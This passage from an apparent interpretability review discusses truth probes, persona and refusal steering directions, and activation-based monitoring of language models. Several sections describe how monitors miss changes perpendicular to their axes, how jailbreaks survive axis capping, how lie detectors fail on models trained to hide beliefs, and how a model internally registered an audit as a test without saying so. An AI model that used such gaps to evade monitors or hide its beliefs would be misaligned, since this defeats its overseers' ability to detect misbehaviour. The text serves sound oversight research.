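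A probe at the position where the model gives its answer came closer. Its reading correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but the direction it read still accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when the persona came from fine-tuning with low-rank adapters.

Ghosh is more confident about the effect than about its mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Removing the directions those probes use may leave information about truth elsewhere, perhaps in a form that linear probes can't detect. The results therefore show that the model's answers don't depend mainly on these directions, but the model may still represent truth in another way that affects its output.

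One candidate for the other route comes from Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, and compared false statements the person would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light, with false statements the person would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The direction of a probe for telling the two kinds apart was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. A model could therefore represent what the character would say separately from what is true.

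Fine-tuning Llama to play these characters changed what it said but barely moved false statements towards "true" on the truth probe. When challenged, the model playing Darwin largely withdrew its claim about the ether. By contrast, emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model misbehave much more widely, moved the truth readings substantially, and the models held to their false claims about half the time. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that truth probes may partly track how coherent or likely a statement is. Even so, two models can make equally false statements while their truth readings differ a great deal, so neither the text nor the probe is enough alone.

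### Reported risk and actual risk

A model's self-reports and its behaviour can also depend on different directions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four open models, using two questionnaires about risk and two risk-taking tasks. They built steering vectors by nine methods and applied each at the same strengths in the questionnaires and the tasks. For comparison, they steered along random directions.

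| Source of the direction | Effect on risk-taking | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk | Beat the random directions in 0 of 40 cases | Beat them in 31 of 40 cases |
| The model's own choices in the tasks | Beat them in 16 of 16 cases | Stayed within their range |

Steering a model to describe itself as a risk-taker did not reliably make it take risks. Directions built from specific instructions about the task weakly shifted both its self-description and its behaviour, and most of their effect on behaviour seems to have come from wording. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions linked to particular words, mostly about quantity, only 32% of that effect remained, compared with 74% for directions built from the model's own choices.

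The directions that changed self-report were nearly perpendicular to those that changed behaviour. Part of this separation may come from the difference in format between a questionnaire and a task, which could be tested by repeating the experiment with reports and choices in the same format. Either way, a model's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence about what it will do. In the Assistant Axis experiments, therefore, the models' changed descriptions of themselves are weaker evidence of a change in conduct than their responses to harmful requests.

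Kocielnik and colleagues also found good evidence that the effects of directions add. When they added a direction that moved behaviour to one that moved self-report, behaviour and self-report moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report direction, the model reported one level of risk and acted on the opposite one in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Unlike Hewitt, they weren't searching for vectors whose sum would do something unexpected. Addition may therefore be a good approximation for many pairs of directions that researchers find from data, though it failed completely for Hewitt's pair.

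### One refusal direction or eleven

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues studied 11 kinds of refusal in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of harmful requests, questions too vague to answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as human. For each kind, they computed a direction as the difference in means between prompts that should be declined and harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

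Stronger steering towards refusal made the models refuse more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones, and this trade-off was nearly the same for every direction. The style of the refusals differed. The direction for humanising questions made the model stress that it was not a person, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Both findings can hold if the directions share a common part. Write each one as

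$$d_i=c\,s+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;p_i,$$

where $s$ is a shared refusal direction and the private parts $p_i$ are perpendicular to $s$ and to one another. The cosine between any two directions is then $c^2$. For cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, $c$ is between 0.63 and 0.77, so a push along any of the 11 directions is also a substantial push along $s$. If only $s$ affects whether the model refuses, every direction gives the same trade-off, and using $d_i$ instead of $s$ just requires a push 1.3 to 1.6 times as long. The private parts can affect the wording.

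The cosines alone are poor evidence for this account. Ten of the 11 directions are calculated using the same pool of harmless prompts, so nearly the same average is subtracted in each case. Suppose the averages for the ten kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts were all equally long and perpendicular to one another. Subtracting the harmless average from any two of the refusal averages would then give directions with a cosine of exactly 0.5, even if those two kinds of refusal had nothing in common.

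Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide better evidence. Joad and colleagues used them to find a small set of features active across the different kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one or a few kinds. Steering along the average of ten refusal features gave the same trade-off as before, while steering along random features had much weaker effects. Other tests indicated that refusals of vague or impossible requests also depend on components that safety refusals don't share.

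The trade-offs may look more alike than they are, because the main results come from very strong steering. In Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests, so the directions had little room to differ. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests also rose together at lower strengths, although the directions for vague and impossible requests took effect more gradually.

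A single direction therefore describes fairly well how to make these models refuse more often, but it leaves out much of how they represent the differences between refusals.

### Monitoring a model along a few axes

If a few directions controlled everything a model did, developers could monitor it by tracking its activation vector $h$ along them. The monitor would compute $w^\top h$ for each axis $w$ and raise an alarm when the value was unusual. But a change perpendicular to all the axes doesn't alter the readings. Ten axes in a space of 4,096 dimensions leave 4,086 independent directions perpendicular to them, all unmonitored. Most of these may be harmless, but developers can't tell which ones are from a normal reading.

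The experiments on risk suggest that a monitor built from questionnaires would track directions that move self-report, so the model's choices could become riskier with little change in the reading. Keeping a reading within its normal range does not remove the problem either. Some jailbreaks still worked when Lu and colleagues capped the Assistant Axis to keep the model's position from falling below the threshold.

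In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) evaluated four lie detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide beliefs, the two detectors that read activations were much less accurate, as was one based on the probabilities of the model's words. The fourth, a judge that read the model's written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

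Sturgeon and colleagues raise a related problem for lie detectors. If training has changed what a model treats as true, the model may contradict what it said earlier without lying, and a detector that assumes fixed beliefs will misread it.

Another approach avoids choosing the axes in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The descriptions can mention things that nobody thought to build a probe for, but they may leave out something that matters, because training rewards reconstructing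 the whole activation, and a small part of it can have a large effect on behaviour.

Fixed axes are still useful because they take little compute to read and can catch known problems. An unusual reading is a reason to investigate, but a normal one is reassuring only if earlier tests have shown that the dangerous behaviour can't easily occur without changing the reading.

### Experiments that would decide

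The most useful experiment is to let a behaviour arise in its usual way, from a prompt or from training, and hold the activation's position along the direction at its normal value. If the behaviour changes by $E$ without this intervention and by $E_{\rm held}$ with it, the share that depends on the direction is

$$\frac{E-E_{\rm held}}{E}.$$

Suppose a persona raises the rate of false answers from 5% to 65%, and the rate is still 59% when the position along the direction is held at its value without the persona. The increase falls from 60 points to 54, so holding the position removes $(60-54)/60$, or 10%, of the persona's effect. Researchers should also do the reverse, copying only the position along the direction from a run with the persona into a run without it. If both interventions have large effects, the model probably uses the direction. If steering works at high strength but these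 two interventions do little, the direction can cause the behaviour but is not how the model usually produces it. The experiment should include random directions for comparison and also hold the position at later layers, which could otherwise restore what the intervention removed.

Researchers could measure how often Hewitt's effects occur by taking several hundred vectors built from labelled examples and choosing pairs of them before seeing any results. They would steer with each vector at many strengths, and with the sum of each pair, staying within the range of positions that ordinary text produces. They would then count how often changing the strength changes the kind of behaviour, and how often a sum fails to give both expected behaviours. If these failures were rare, the linear hypothesis would be a reasonable working rule for such vectors; if they were common, the objection about unnatural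 vectors would be much weaker.

For refusal, each category should have its own matched harmless prompts, because a shared baseline could itself make the categories' directions overlap. Researchers could then steer towards refusal separately with the part the directions share and the parts specific to each category, at strengths where the model refuses about half of the requests. If the common-part account is right, the shared part should change how often the model refuses, and the category-specific parts should change only how it refuses.

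A monitor needs testing on models that learned to misbehave through kinds of training its designers did not use to build it. The results should show how often these models misbehave while the monitor's readings stay normal, separately for each kind of training, because a good average could hide one kind whose misbehaviour the monitor misses completely.
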